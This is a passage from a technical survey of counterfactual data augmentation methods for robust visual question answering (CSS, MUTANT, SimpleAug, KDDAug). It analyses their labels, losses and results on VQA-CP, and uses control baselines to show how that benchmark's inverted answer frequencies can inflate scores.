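During training, LMH (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) combines a main model and a bias model as log A + g · log B, where A and B are their respective probabilities and g is a learned weight for each example. If B favours the correct answer, the sum is nearly right, so training does little to make the main model learn that answer from the question. The main model learns more from examples where the bias points to a wrong answer. Only the main model runs at test time.

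CSS added 6.5 points to LMH but only 1.5 to the plain model. If the masked examples were enough to teach a model to use the image, the plain model should have gained more. One likely reason for its small gain is that an empty label lowers the score of "green" without raising that of any other colour, whereas the edited bananas came with a new correct answer. With CSS, a model can learn to give every answer a low score when a region or word is missing, and still use language bias when nothing is missing. The gaps left by masking then act as an editing artefact, since they occur only in the counterfactual examples. Combining CSS with an ensemble is not always enough either, since RUBi gained only 1.4 points.

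Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering*, tested the relabelling without the masking. They trained on each example twice, the second time with the model's top answers removed from the label. This raised LMH to 58.12%, compared with 58.11% for the full CSS method in their experiments. It brought the plain model to 42.12%, slightly more than Chen and colleagues got by adding CSS to it. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, made an even simpler change, also training a plain model to push its scores for all answers towards zero on a fixed 1% of the unedited examples. This raised its accuracy from 40.1% to 48.9%.

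The masks do matter in-domain. On VQA v2, relabelling without masks reduced LMH's accuracy from 56.35% to 43.29%, while full CSS reduced it only to 53.15%. Chen and colleagues reported a smaller drop for CSS, from 61.64% to 59.91%. A plausible explanation for the masks' effect is that without them, the model gets contradictory labels for the same input, whereas masking at least makes the inputs different.

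Chen and colleagues varied how much to mask in ablations that all used LMH. Using the 0.65 threshold to set the number of masked objects worked better than always masking one, three or five. In questions, masking a single word worked best. They compared these settings on the VQA-CP test set, which makes the reported scores somewhat optimistic. They did not try masking random objects, which would have shown whether the selection matters.

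The original CSS paper tested whether CSS made the model rely on more relevant objects. For each test question, it identified the image region that most influenced the model's answer and measured how similar the region's name was to the nouns in the question and answer. The average similarity rose from 29.67% for LMH to 33.43% with CSS. But CSS uses the same similarity measure to shortlist objects, so the test partly rewards the model for following the rule used in training. The 2021 version gave credit only when the model's answer was correct. By that measure, the original CSS scored lower than LMH (16.54% against 17.81%), even though it answered more questions correctly.

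### Masks from human attention

People can also choose what to mask. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, used existing maps of the regions that people looked at to answer VQA questions. They masked every region whose overlap score with the map was above 0.2 and always set the target to zero for all answers. Neither the mask nor the label depends on the model being trained, so its bias cannot affect them. However, the maps covered only about 7% of the training examples.

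Selecting regions by position can also include irrelevant objects near the relevant one. In GQA, another VQA dataset, *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* counted an average of 2.6 relevant objects per question when matching them by meaning and 5.4 when matching them by position.

The location of the masks hardly seems to affect accuracy on VQA-CP. Han and colleagues ran the object-masking part of CSS with human attention maps, and then with the maps inverted, so that it treated the regions people had ignored as important. Accuracy was 57.91% with the correct maps and 58.05% with the inverted ones.

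The correct maps did improve grounding, which is the model's reliance on the relevant regions. Han and colleagues measured this by how much more often the model focused on the right region when its answer was correct than when it was wrong. The difference was 11.44 percentage points with the correct maps and 6.45 with the inverted ones. Masking the wrong objects therefore weakens grounding, but this does not show up in accuracy on VQA-CP.

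### Gradient supervision

Ordinary training treats the two members of a counterfactual pair as separate examples, so the model gets no information about which examples belong together. Teney and colleagues added a loss that uses the difference between them. Let x_i be the features of the masked image, x_j those of the original, and f the model's score for the correct answer. The loss is

L_GS = 1 − (g · d) / (‖g‖ ‖d‖), with g = ∇f(x_i) and d = x_j − x_i.

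The gradient g is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and d is the change that restores the masked object. The loss is 0 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Training minimizes the usual loss plus this one weighted by λ.

The justification is that for a small edit, f(x_j) − f(x_i) is approximately g · d. For a gradient of a given length, the score therefore changes most between the two images when g points along d. The approximation is less reliable when the edit masks several objects at once. The loss also assumes that the edit changes only what was intended, since d contains every difference between the two images. If the edits have a consistent side effect, the loss trains the model to respond to that side effect as well.

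Teney and colleagues tested gradient supervision on images and text. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for object labelling, where it gives mean average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks the objects that are present above those that are absent:

| Test | No counterfactuals | Counterfactuals added | With gradient supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2, excluding yes/no and number questions | 43.3 | 45.0 | 44.7 |
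| The same, showing only the regions people looked at | 40.6 | 40.6 | 38.3 |
| Object labelling, original photographs | 71.8 | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| Object labelling, photographs with objects removed | 58.1 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Film reviews edited to reverse the sentiment | 55.3 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| Inference between sentences, tested on another dataset | 46.0 | 42.4 | 46.8 |

The VQA results are mixed. Gradient supervision slightly lowered both scores for the plain model in the table. With a stronger model, tested on all question types, it raised accuracy from 46.0% to 46.8% on VQA-CP and from 44.2% to 46.2% on the version with only the attended regions, but in-domain accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.4%.

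The object-labelling results are more consistent. When Teney and colleagues computed d from randomly paired images instead of true pairs, the score on photographs with objects removed was 63.9%, no better than without the extra loss. This suggests that the true pairing carries useful information. But the same tool removed objects from both the training and test photographs, so part of the 5.9-point gain from adding counterfactuals may come from the model recognizing traces of the tool's edits.

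In the last row, adding human-edited sentences made the model worse on another dataset, much as Joshi and He found with RoBERTa. Adding gradient supervision more than reversed this drop. These text experiments used very small models that ignore word order, so it is unclear how far the result applies to modern language models.

### The contrastive version

The 2021 version of CSS replaced the all-or-nothing labels with graded ones. The target for each original answer is 1 − P⁺, where P⁺ is the probability the model assigns to that answer from the selected regions alone. If the model gives "green" a probability of 0.7 from the tie alone, the target for the image without the tie is 0.3. With a biased model, common answers get a low target even if the masking missed the tie.

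The larger change was a contrastive loss. For each original example, Chen and colleagues picked a positive example with the same question type and answer, such as a photograph of a green kite with the question "What color is the kite?" The negatives were two masked versions of the positive (one with objects masked, one with a word masked) and two randomly chosen combinations of image and question. The "global" form of the loss is

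L = −log [ exp(s_p/τ) / (exp(s_p/τ) + Σ_i exp(s_i/τ)) ],

where s_p is the cosine similarity between the model's answer scores for the original and the positive, s_i is the same for the original and each negative, and τ is a constant, set to 1. A "local" form uses only the probability of the correct answer, raising it for the original and lowering it for the negatives.

With LMH, the global loss raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 59.54% to 61.66%. It also removed the drop in in-domain accuracy caused by CSS, reaching 62.37% on VQA v2 compared with 61.64% for LMH alone. But most of the gain on VQA-CP v2 did not require masked examples. Random negatives alone gave 60.74%, and masked ones alone gave 61.13%.

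The local loss raised the plain model from 40.84% to 56.55%, so a large gain on VQA-CP does not require an ensemble. The size of the gain does seem to depend on the benchmark. Chen and colleagues also tested on GQA-OOD, which measures accuracy on rare answers separately. The plain model scored 42.90% on rare answers without counterfactual examples and 43.37% with the full method. That is a gain of half a point, compared with almost 17 points on VQA-CP. Masking with graded labels but no contrastive loss did better on rare answers, at 44.40%, though overall accuracy fell from 46.96% to 46.17%.

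The benefit was also smaller with pretrained features. When Chen and colleagues used image and question features from LXMERT, a model pretrained on images and text, LMH reached 59.66% on VQA-CP without counterfactual examples. The full method raised this by 6.1 points, compared with 9.2 points with the older features.

### Later uses

Researchers still build on CSS, mostly as one part of a larger method. *SC-ML* (2023) separates image features that are relevant to the question from those that are not, and uses the irrelevant ones as the counterfactual input. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual causal inference for robust visual question answering*, combine CSS with causal graphs and a contrastive loss. They report improvements on VQA-CP v2 and VQA v2, so the evaluation still relies on a benchmark where relabelling alone can produce large gains.

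The idea has also spread beyond VQA. *Enhancing Interpretability and Effectiveness in Recommendation with Numerical Features* (2025) applies it to recommender systems. It changes numerical features instead of masking objects, and is more likely to choose important features. *Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework* (2026) instead applies counterfactual inference to large vision-language models. It builds on a method that compares the model's outputs for the original image and a noisy copy.

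*CAGE-SGG* (2026) gives some evidence that the choice of edit matters when the test measures grounding. Its task is to identify relations between objects, such as whether a person is riding a horse or standing next to it. Masking objects improved grounding, but edits designed to break the specific relation improved it more.

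## Removing objects or re-pairing real images: MUTANT and KDDAug

CSS can remove answers from a label but cannot supply new ones. *MUTANT* (Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) edited photographs and questions in ways that let a program work out the new answer. Other researchers paired unedited photographs with questions that people had written about different photographs, and had a program fill in the answers. The survey *Robust Visual Question Answering* (2023) calls these approaches synthetic-based and pairing-based, respectively. Both raised the accuracy of a plain model, UpDn, on VQA-CP v2 by 10 to 22 points, but they also produced many doubtful labels.

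### How MUTANT edits images and questions

The photographs in VQA v2 come from COCO, where people have outlined objects from 80 categories. MUTANT treats an object as critical if its category, or a related word such as "lady" for "person", appears in the question or answer. To edit an image, it picks a critical category, blanks out some of its objects at random, and uses an inpainting network to fill the holes with plausible background. It can also invert an object's colours. Removing an object that is not critical gives a label-preserving edit.

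In the table, n is the original answer to a counting question and m the number of objects removed.

| Edit | Example | New answer | Number made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove objects | Take one of two people out of the picture | n becomes n − m; "yes" becomes "no" if all the objects go | 159,899 |
| Invert colours | Turn yellow bananas blue | The inverse colour | 30,759 |
| Negate the question | "Is the lady not holding the baby?" | "Yes" and "no" swap | 237,611 |
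| Substitute a word | "Is the cat holding the baby?" | "No", or a category such as "size" | 146,814 |
| Mask a word | "How many ___ are there?" | A category such as "number" | 104,666 |

This makes about 679,000 examples, or 1.5 for each original, and 72% of them have an edited question. Questions that no longer have a definite answer get a category as their answer. Gokhale and colleagues created the categories by sorting the dataset's answers into 50 clusters by word similarity and naming the clusters by hand.

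### Testing MUTANT's labels

Gokhale and colleagues report no human check of the new labels, and their rule for counting questions can produce wrong ones. The rule takes the original answer and subtracts the number of removed objects, which is right only if the original answer counted every removed object. Suppose a photograph shows five people, two of them wearing hats, and the question is how many people are wearing hats. If the program removes the three people without hats, the rule gives −1, but the correct answer is still 2.

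The yes/no rule has a similar problem. One of the paper's examples is a photograph of three people with the question "Is the lady holding the baby?" The lady and the baby both belong to the category "person". If the program removes one person at random, it has a two in three chance of removing the lady or the baby, and if it removes two, it always removes at least one of them. The label stays "yes" in every case, because at least one person is left.

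For colours, the program inverts the colour named in the answer and picks the nearest of a short list of basic web colours. This works for yellow, which becomes blue. But mid-grey inverts to mid-grey, so the label does not change. The standard web value for brown inverts to a light turquoise, and the nearest colour on the list, by straight-line distance between colour values, is silver. COCO also has no category for shirts, so for a question about a man's shirt, the matching object is the whole man, and inverting his colours would also change his skin.

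Some of the edited questions are odder still. For a man in a blue shirt, the paper gives "What is not the color of the man's shirt?" with the answer "Magenta". Any colour except blue would be a true answer, but only magenta is labelled correct. The inverse of blue is yellow, not magenta. "Is this not bread?" gets the answer "no" when the picture shows bread, though many English speakers would say "yes".

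These strange questions may do little harm, because the test set, as Gokhale and colleagues note, contains no negated yes/no questions. Accuracy on ordinary yes/no questions still rose sharply, probably because negation makes "yes" and "no" equally common after the same opening words. That weakens language bias even if the model learns nothing about the image. But a model that detects the "not" could keep the bias and reverse it for negated questions, much as the traffic-light model could use an editing trace.

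### What removal does to neighbouring objects

The main text of *MUTANT* describes blanking all the pixels in an object's bounding box, the smallest rectangle that contains it, but the appendix describes blanking only the area inside the object's outline. The difference matters when objects are close together. A box around the lady would contain most of the baby in her arms, so removing her would probably remove both. Only one of the three people would remain, but the label would be "two". Such errors are systematic, since the label is always too high and they occur mainly in crowded scenes. Blanking only the area inside the lady's outline would keep the baby, but with nothing holding it up.

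An earlier object-removal study, *Towards Causal VQA*, had stricter rules. For counting questions, Agarwal and colleagues used a photograph only if the number of outlined objects equalled the answer and all ten people had given that answer. They removed one small object at a time, and only if its slightly enlarged outline touched no other object of the same kind. These rules avoid most of the errors above, but about 71% of the eligible counting questions had no object that could be removed. The final set had about 12,700 edited examples.

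Three human judges checked only the label-preserving edits, not these counting edits. Each judge accepted 95% to 98% of the answers. At least one judge thought the answer was wrong in 3.9% of cases and ambiguous in 5.7%.

Their results also suggest that slight damage to neighbouring objects matters little. The label-preserving edits allowed the removed object to overlap the relevant one by up to 10%. When Agarwal and colleagues excluded every case with overlap, the share of answers that changed for the least stable model fell only from 17.9% to 17.2%.

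Training on the counting edits made models more consistent. The share of pairs in which the three models failed to lower their answer by exactly one fell from 73–84% to 44–51%, while their accuracy on real photographs fell by 0.6 to 1.6 points. However, the same inpainting network had edited the training and test images, and every inpainted training image had a count one lower than its original. A model could therefore have learned to subtract one whenever it detected inpainting. When Agarwal and colleagues added label-preserving edits, which have the same inpainting traces but unchanged answers, the failure rate rose to 52–60%. The rise fits this explanation, but it could also have occurred because the counting edits made up a smaller share of the training mixture.

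### MUTANT's consistency loss and results

Besides adding examples, Gokhale and colleagues changed how the model learns from them. Their pairwise consistency loss compares an original with its edited version:

L = | cos(a, a*) − cos(p, p*) |

Here a and a* are vectors for the correct answers to the original and edited examples, and p and p* are vectors for the model's answers. If the correct answer changes from "two" to "one", the model's two answers should be as similar to each other as "two" is to "one". If the correct answer stays the same, the model's answers should be identical. The loss is also zero if the model swaps the two answers, saying "one" for the original image and "two" for the edited one, so the ordinary loss has to teach the model which answer belongs to which image.

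They made two other changes. "Answer projection" trains the model to place its combined representation of image and question close to the vector of the correct answer. "Type exposure" has the model predict the question type and rule out answers that do not suit it, so that any colour, however rare, remains a candidate for a colour question. The table shows overall accuracy on VQA-CP v2, in percent, as they added these parts:

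| Training | UpDn | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 39.7 | 46.2 |
| Plus edited examples | 50.2 | 59.7 |
| Plus answer projection and type exposure | 55.8 | 64.7 |
| Plus pairwise consistency | 61.7 | 69.5 |

The edited examples alone account for about half of the total gain. The consistency loss added between 0.8 and 6.7 points, depending on which other parts were used. Gokhale and colleagues did not test answer projection or type exposure without edited examples, so those two parts might have helped on VQA-CP by themselves.

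In-domain accuracy fell from 63.5% to 62.6% for UpDn and from 74.2% to 70.2% for LXMERT. Unlike CSS, MUTANT did worse when combined with LMH, and UpDn's score on VQA-CP dropped to 55.4%. Gokhale and colleagues suggest that LMH also suppresses useful links between questions and answers, such as the link between "What sport" and the names of sports.

Image edits added little once the questions had been edited. With all the extra losses, LXMERT reached 64.9% with image edits alone, 67.9% with question edits alone and 69.5% with both. There were more than twice as many question edits as image edits, so these results do not show that a single question edit helps more than a single image edit.

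### SimpleAug: real images, real questions, answers by rule

In *Discovering the Unknown Knowns*, Kil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observed that VQA v2 has only about six questions per image, although many of the questions written for other images would also suit that image. Their method, SimpleAug, extracts the nouns from a question, finds other training images that contain those objects, and assigns each new image-question pair an answer by rule. As in VQA v2, the same question then appears with different answers, but the new pairs are not strictly counterfactual examples, because two photographs differ in many ways.

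Five crowd workers judged 2,500 of the new examples. The table shows how often they thought that the question made sense for the image and that the answer was correct:

| Question type | Rule for the answer | Question makes sense | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | "Yes" if a detector finds all the nouns in the image, "no" if it finds only some | 82.6% | 52.2% |
| Colour | The colour that the detector reports for the object | 87.2% | 77.2% |
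| Number | The number of such objects annotated in COCO | 89.2% | 60.8% |
| "What" | The original answer, if the new image contains that object | 88.0% | 80.2% |

The yes/no answers are barely better than chance, because the rule ignores everything except the nouns. For example, it answers "yes" to "Is the cat on the pillow?" for any picture with a cat and a pillow, even if the cat is on the floor. The counting rule likewise answers "How many giraffes are eating?" with the total number of giraffes.

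The examples helped despite these wrong answers. SimpleAug raised UpDn's accuracy from 39.7% to 52.7% on VQA-CP v2, and from 63.5% to 64.3% on VQA v2. Adding only the new yes/no examples raised accuracy on yes/no questions in VQA-CP from 42.3% to 68.6%. The original 42.3% was below chance because the model had learned answer frequencies that the test reverses, and even labels that are close to random can weaken its reliance on them.

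Kil and colleagues also tried to filter out wrong answers. They dropped a question if the rule failed to reproduce its original answer on its original image, and they dropped a new example if it contradicted an existing answer to a similar question about the same image. Removing these checks lowered accuracy on yes/no questions in VQA-CP only slightly, from 65.2% to 64.0%.

Wrong labels do much clearer damage in-domain. A model trained only on SimpleAug's examples scored 39.6% on VQA v2, compared with 63.5% for one trained on the originals. On VQA-CP it scored 51.6%, almost as high as a model trained on both. In their main experiments, Kil and colleagues trained on the original examples, then the new ones, then the originals again. They suggest that the last stage corrects some of what the model learned from the wrong labels.

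SimpleAug has a second component that swaps the questions of two images if the questions are nearly identical in meaning. It keeps the resulting example only if the answer is rare for that question, occurring fewer than five times. This component alone raised UpDn to 52.6% on VQA-CP, about the same as the full method. Adding rare answers is especially helpful on VQA-CP; it raised accuracy on VQA v2 by only 0.2 points.

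### KDDAug: soft answers from two teachers

KDDAug, introduced by Chen, Zheng and Xiao (2022) in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Robust Visual Question Answering*, keeps the re-pairing but replaces SimpleAug's single answers with soft ones, which spread probability over several answers. A photograph of a pizza with the question "What garnish is on the pizza?" can then have "pepperoni", "peppers" and "cheese" as answers. KDDAug accepts a pair if a detector finds all the question's nouns in the image, so in principle it works for any type of question.

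The soft answers come from two "teachers" taken from a single model trained with LMH and CSS. The first is the whole ensemble, including a question-only model, and it scores 63.0% on VQA v2 but 36.9% on VQA-CP. The second is the main model alone, which scores 60.2% on VQA v2 and 58.1% on VQA-CP.

For each pair, KDDAug gives more weight to the teacher that seems less biased. Let b be the distribution of answers to that question type in the training data, and p₁ and p₂ the teachers' predictions. The cross-entropy X_k = −Σ b log p_k, summed over all answers, is larger the more a prediction departs from b. The paper writes the weights with reciprocals, but they simplify to

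w₁ = X₁ / (X₁ + X₂) and w₂ = X₂ / (X₁ + X₂),

and the soft answer is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂.

Suppose the question is about the colour of a tie, and the usual answers are blue (50%), green (30%) and red (20%). The first teacher predicts 60% blue, 30% green and 10% red, which is close to the usual frequencies, while the second predicts 10% blue, 80% green and 10% red. The cross-entropies are about 1.08 and 1.68, so the teachers' weights are 39% and 61%. The soft answer is therefore about 60% green, 30% blue and 10% red.

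The formula does not distinguish a biased prediction from a correct but common one, so it gives the second teacher more weight even when the tie is blue. Like the relabelling in CSS, it shifts labels away from common answers, which suits VQA-CP.

The weighting made a large difference to UpDn's accuracy there:

| How KDDAug combines the teachers | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| First teacher only | 43.1% | 62.9% |
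| Second teacher only | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| Equal weights | 53.1% | 63.5% |
| Weights from the formula | 60.2% | 62.9% |

The final score is only about two points above the second teacher's, so much of KDDAug's success on VQA-CP comes from a model that other methods had already debiased. KDDAug improved the scores of RUBi, LMH and the later version of CSS on both benchmarks, but UpDn's in-domain score fell by 0.4 points.

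KDDAug still uses rules for colour, number and "what" questions with a single noun, where a rule-based answer like SimpleAug's replaces b in the cross-entropies and p₁ in the final mixture. The second teacher gets more weight the more its prediction differs from the rule-based answer, which limits the harm when that answer is wrong. In a version without the swapped questions, adding these rule-based answers raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 53.0% to 59.0% but lowered it on VQA v2 from 61.6% to 61.1%.

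KDDAug can filter its examples with CLIP to reduce their number. For each noun in the question, CLIP scores how well the image matches "a photo of" that noun, and the filter keeps the image-question pairs with the highest average scores. Keeping the top 10%, or about 409,000 examples instead of 4.1 million, reduced accuracy on VQA-CP only from 60.2% to 59.4%. The filter favours images in which the objects are prominent, but it does not check the answers.

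In another experiment, Chen, Zheng and Xiao used CLIP to rank SimpleAug's answers by how well they matched the image, leaving out yes/no questions. Training on the higher-ranked half gave 46.4% on VQA-CP, and training on the lower-ranked half gave 45.1%. When soft answers replaced SimpleAug's for the same pairs, the scores were 59.9% and 60.0%. The method of assigning answers therefore mattered far more than which half they used. But nobody checked how many answers in each half were wrong, and CLIP's ranking is only a rough measure of that.

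Zheng, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Improving Data Augmentation for Robust Visual Question Answering with Effective Curriculum Learning*, instead changed the order of training, starting with the KDDAug examples on which the model's loss was lowest and gradually adding harder ones. This raised UpDn to 61.8% on VQA-CP and 63.2% on VQA v2, possibly because wrong labels often produce a high loss, so the model sees fewer of them early on.

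### Unnatural images or wrong answers

Editing an image lets a program control what changes, but the result may look unnatural, with a blue banana or a badly filled hole. Re-pairing a real image with a new question keeps the image natural, but no person has answered that question about it. With ordinary training and the same base model, the two approaches scored about the same on VQA-CP, 50.2% with MUTANT's 679,000 edited examples and 52.7% with SimpleAug's roughly three million re-paired ones. MUTANT's labels can be wrong too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of unnatural images. The results are also dated, since UpDn and LXMERT are from 2018 and 2019 and are far weaker than current models.

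Later work has continued both approaches. *QIRL* (2025) pairs questions with images generated to be irrelevant to them and trains the model to recognize the mismatch, which avoids having to assign answers.

Removal tools have improved, but they still need care. *CrimEdit* (2025) reports that plain inpainting models often put random objects into the hole, which could make a count wrong. An object can also leave evidence outside its outline, so *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) uses a tool that also removes shadows and reflections. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) selects its cases much as Agarwal and colleagues did. It removes only objects that cover 1.5% to 20% of the image and barely overlap others, from scenes with at most ten objects.

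Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Blueprints*, combined image and question edits much as MUTANT did, but for a seven-billion-parameter multimodal language model that answers questions about spatial relations. An image editor removes all the objects that the question mentions, so the new answer is "0" for counting questions and "question and image do not match" for the rest. In other examples, a language model changes a word in the question to its opposite, such as "left" to "right", which flips the answer. A language model then discards examples whose new answer does not follow from the edit.

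Leaving out these edited examples lowered in-domain accuracy only from 92.7% to 91.4%, but it lowered accuracy on two out-of-distribution tests from 79.7% to 68.3% and from 70.2% to 62.9%. Every edited image has one of two answers, so a model could learn to give one of those answers whenever it detects traces of editing. This shortcut cannot explain the gain from the edited examples, because the images in these two tests are unedited. However, Ma and colleagues removed the image and question edits together, so the gain could have come mostly from the question edits.

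## Control experiments on the VQA-CP benchmark

CSS and MUTANT made their largest gains on VQA-CP, but that benchmark's answer frequencies are roughly inverted between training and test, and a model can exploit this without using the image. If 90% of the answers to questions beginning "Is there a" were "no" in training and 90% were "yes" in the test set, a program that always gave the rarer training answer would be right 90% of the time.

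Researchers can unintentionally produce a method that benefits from VQA-CP's inverted answer frequencies. The benchmark has no official validation set, so most researchers chose their settings by test accuracy, according to *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. If a setting controls how strongly a method suppresses common answers, choosing it this way favours the value that best fits the inverted frequencies.

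### Random guesses and random images

As controls, Teney, Kafle and colleagues built several baselines that are useless in practice. The simplest counts how often each answer follows each question prefix in training, then picks an answer at random, weighting each one by the reciprocal of its count. If "no" occurred 900 times and "yes" 100 times, the weights are 1/900 and 1/100, so it answers "yes" 90% of the time. It ignores very rare answers, so the only numbers it ever gives are "1", "2" and "3".

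Another baseline deletes the top answer of an ordinary UpDn model at test time. A third trains UpDn on each question twice, once with its own image and once with a random image from the same batch. For the random image, the loss is a weight λ times the probability that the model assigns to the original answer. The model therefore learns not to give that answer when the image doesn't support it.

The table shows accuracy on VQA-CP v2, in percent. The last column shows accuracy on an in-domain test of 8,000 questions held out from the training set.

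| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | Overall | In-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 38.82 | 64.73 |
| Random guesses, training frequencies | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 10.44 | 37.62 |
| Random guesses, inverted frequencies | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 31.81 | 24.35 |
| UpDn, top answer deleted | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 40.61 | 30.90 |
| UpDn, random images, λ = 5 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 | 51.15 | 59.28 |
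| UpDn, random images, λ = 12 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 55.37 | 54.24 |

On yes/no and number questions, the inverted guesses beat every published method in the comparison. They fail on "other" questions, such as those about colours and objects, because these have over a thousand possible answers.

Random images raised overall accuracy by 16.6 points but lowered in-domain accuracy by 10.5. Increasing λ from 5 to 12 raised overall accuracy by 4.2 points but lowered the "other" score by 1.8 and in-domain accuracy by 5. Researchers who select by overall test accuracy would therefore favor λ = 12 despite its lower scores on the other two measures.

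The usual in-domain test misses most of this loss in accuracy. Researchers typically retrain their method on VQA v2 and test it there, which amounts to testing a different model. Answers in VQA v2 are more balanced, so suppressing the common ones changes less. In that test, random images with λ = 12 lowered accuracy only from 59.93% to 57.24%. The small in-domain drops reported for CSS with LMH (1.7 points) and MUTANT with UpDn (0.9 points) also come from retrained models, so they may understate the loss.

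Many targets in the random-image method are wrong. If the question is "Is it sunny?" and the answer is "yes", a random outdoor photograph may well be sunny too, but the method still penalizes "yes". Yes/no accuracy nearly doubled despite these errors, so a high VQA-CP score is poor evidence that wrong labels are harmless.

### CSS and MUTANT by answer type

The "other" questions are more informative because inverting the frequencies does not help with them. The next table gives the reported scores for CSS (Chen and colleagues), which masks objects and words, and MUTANT (Gokhale and colleagues), which removes or recolours objects and rewrites questions. "Full MUTANT" uses the extra losses as well as the edited examples.

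| Training | Yes/no | Number | Other | Overall | Overall gain | Part of gain from "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn (Chen) | 41.93 | 12.68 | 45.91 | 39.68 | – | – |
| UpDn + CSS | 43.96 | 12.78 | 47.48 | 41.16 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| LMH | 69.81 | 44.46 | 45.54 | 52.45 | – | – |
| LMH + CSS | 84.37 | 49.42 | 48.21 | 58.95 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| UpDn (Gokhale) | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 | 39.74 | – | – |
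| UpDn + edited examples | 61.45 | 35.87 | 50.14 | 50.16 | 10.4 | 2.3 |
| UpDn + full MUTANT | 88.90 | 49.68 | 50.78 | 61.72 | 22.0 | 2.6 |
| LXMERT | 42.84 | 18.91 | 55.51 | 46.23 | – | – |
| LXMERT + edited examples | 73.19 | 32.85 | 59.29 | 59.69 | 13.5 | 2.1 |
| LXMERT + full MUTANT | 93.15 | 67.17 | 57.78 | 69.52 | 23.3 | 1.3 |

The last column is derived from the mix of test questions, which the published scores imply is about 29% yes/no, 15% number and 56% "other". CSS raised LMH's "other" score by 2.67 points, which contributes 0.56 × 2.67, or about 1.5 points, to the overall gain of 6.5. The figure for UpDn with edited examples is approximate, because its three scores imply an overall accuracy of about 51%, not 50.16%.

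"Other" questions make up more than half of the test but account for only 23% of the gain from adding CSS to LMH, 12% of full MUTANT's gain with UpDn and 5% of its gain with LXMERT. CSS's small gain on the plain model is the exception, as most of it comes from "other" questions.

MUTANT's edited examples improved the "other" score by about 4 points for both UpDn and LXMERT. The extra losses then added 11.6 points to UpDn's overall accuracy but only 0.6 to its "other" score. For LXMERT, they added 9.8 points overall, but the "other" score fell by 1.5. When Gokhale and colleagues left out type exposure, UpDn's overall accuracy still rose from 50.2% to 57.5%, but its "other" score fell from 50.1% to 41.9%.

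The image edits look weaker when judged by accuracy on "other" questions than by overall accuracy. With image edits alone and all the extra losses, LXMERT's overall score rose by 18.6 points, but its score on "other" questions was 53.80%, below the 55.51% it reached without any edits. With question edits alone, it scored 56.09% on those questions.

Overall accuracy is also easy to inflate. Teney, Kafle and colleagues note that a simple classifier can recognize the answer type of more than 99% of questions. One could therefore answer "other" questions with an ordinary UpDn model and the rest with inverted random guesses. Given their figures and the mix of questions above, this combination would score about 57%, almost 5 points more than LMH and within 2 points of LMH with CSS.

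### What a comparison between papers can show

On yes/no and number questions, LMH with CSS scored 84.37% and 49.42%, almost the same as the inverted random guesses (83.25% and 49.30%). A model could therefore reach such scores without using the image, but CSS doesn't necessarily work this way, since two methods with the same accuracy can answer different questions correctly.

One MUTANT result provides some evidence against that explanation. Gokhale and colleagues trained LXMERT on VQA-CP with edited examples, then tested it on VQA v2 without retraining. It scored 67.63% overall and 88.56% on yes/no questions. Guessing from VQA v2's own answer frequencies gets only about 66% of yes/no questions right, and guessing from inverted VQA-CP frequencies should do no better, so the model must have used the image for many of these questions. But Gokhale and colleagues did not report the same test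 for LXMERT trained on VQA-CP without the edits. LXMERT may have learned to use images during pretraining, so it is unclear how much the edits contributed.

Baselines also differ between papers. Zhao and Jiang (2026), in *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias*, trained their own LXMERT baseline and got 46.34% overall, close to Gokhale and colleagues' 46.23%. On "other" questions, however, their baseline scored 48.16%, compared with 55.51% for Gokhale and colleagues' baseline. Full MUTANT scored 57.78% on these questions, which is 2.3 points above Gokhale and colleagues' baseline but 9.6 above Zhao and Jiang's. A difference of a few points between methods from different papers therefore means little, even if both papers name the same base model.

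### Correct, irrelevant and random hints

Shrestha and colleagues ran control experiments on two methods, HINT and SCR, that train a model to rely on the image regions people consider relevant. HINT trains the model to rank regions by importance as people do. SCR penalizes the model if an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one. Both methods are meant to achieve the same result as object masking, but neither edits images.

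Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned a trained UpDn model on the examples that had human hints, then repeated this with wrong hints. For irrelevant hints, they subtracted each region's importance score from 1, so the least important regions became the most important. For random hints, they drew the scores from a uniform distribution, either once or again in every pass through the data. The table shows average accuracy on VQA-CP v2 over five runs, in percent.

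| Hints | HINT, overall | SCR, overall | SCR, yes/no | SCR, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 |
| Correct | 48.2 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 74.7 | 45.1 |

For each method, the overall scores differed by at most 0.2 points between types of hint, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Models trained with different hints also tended to get the same questions right and wrong, with an overlap of about 90% or more.

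Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work by making the model forget the common training answers. Their own much simpler method, which pushes all answer scores towards zero, had the same effect.

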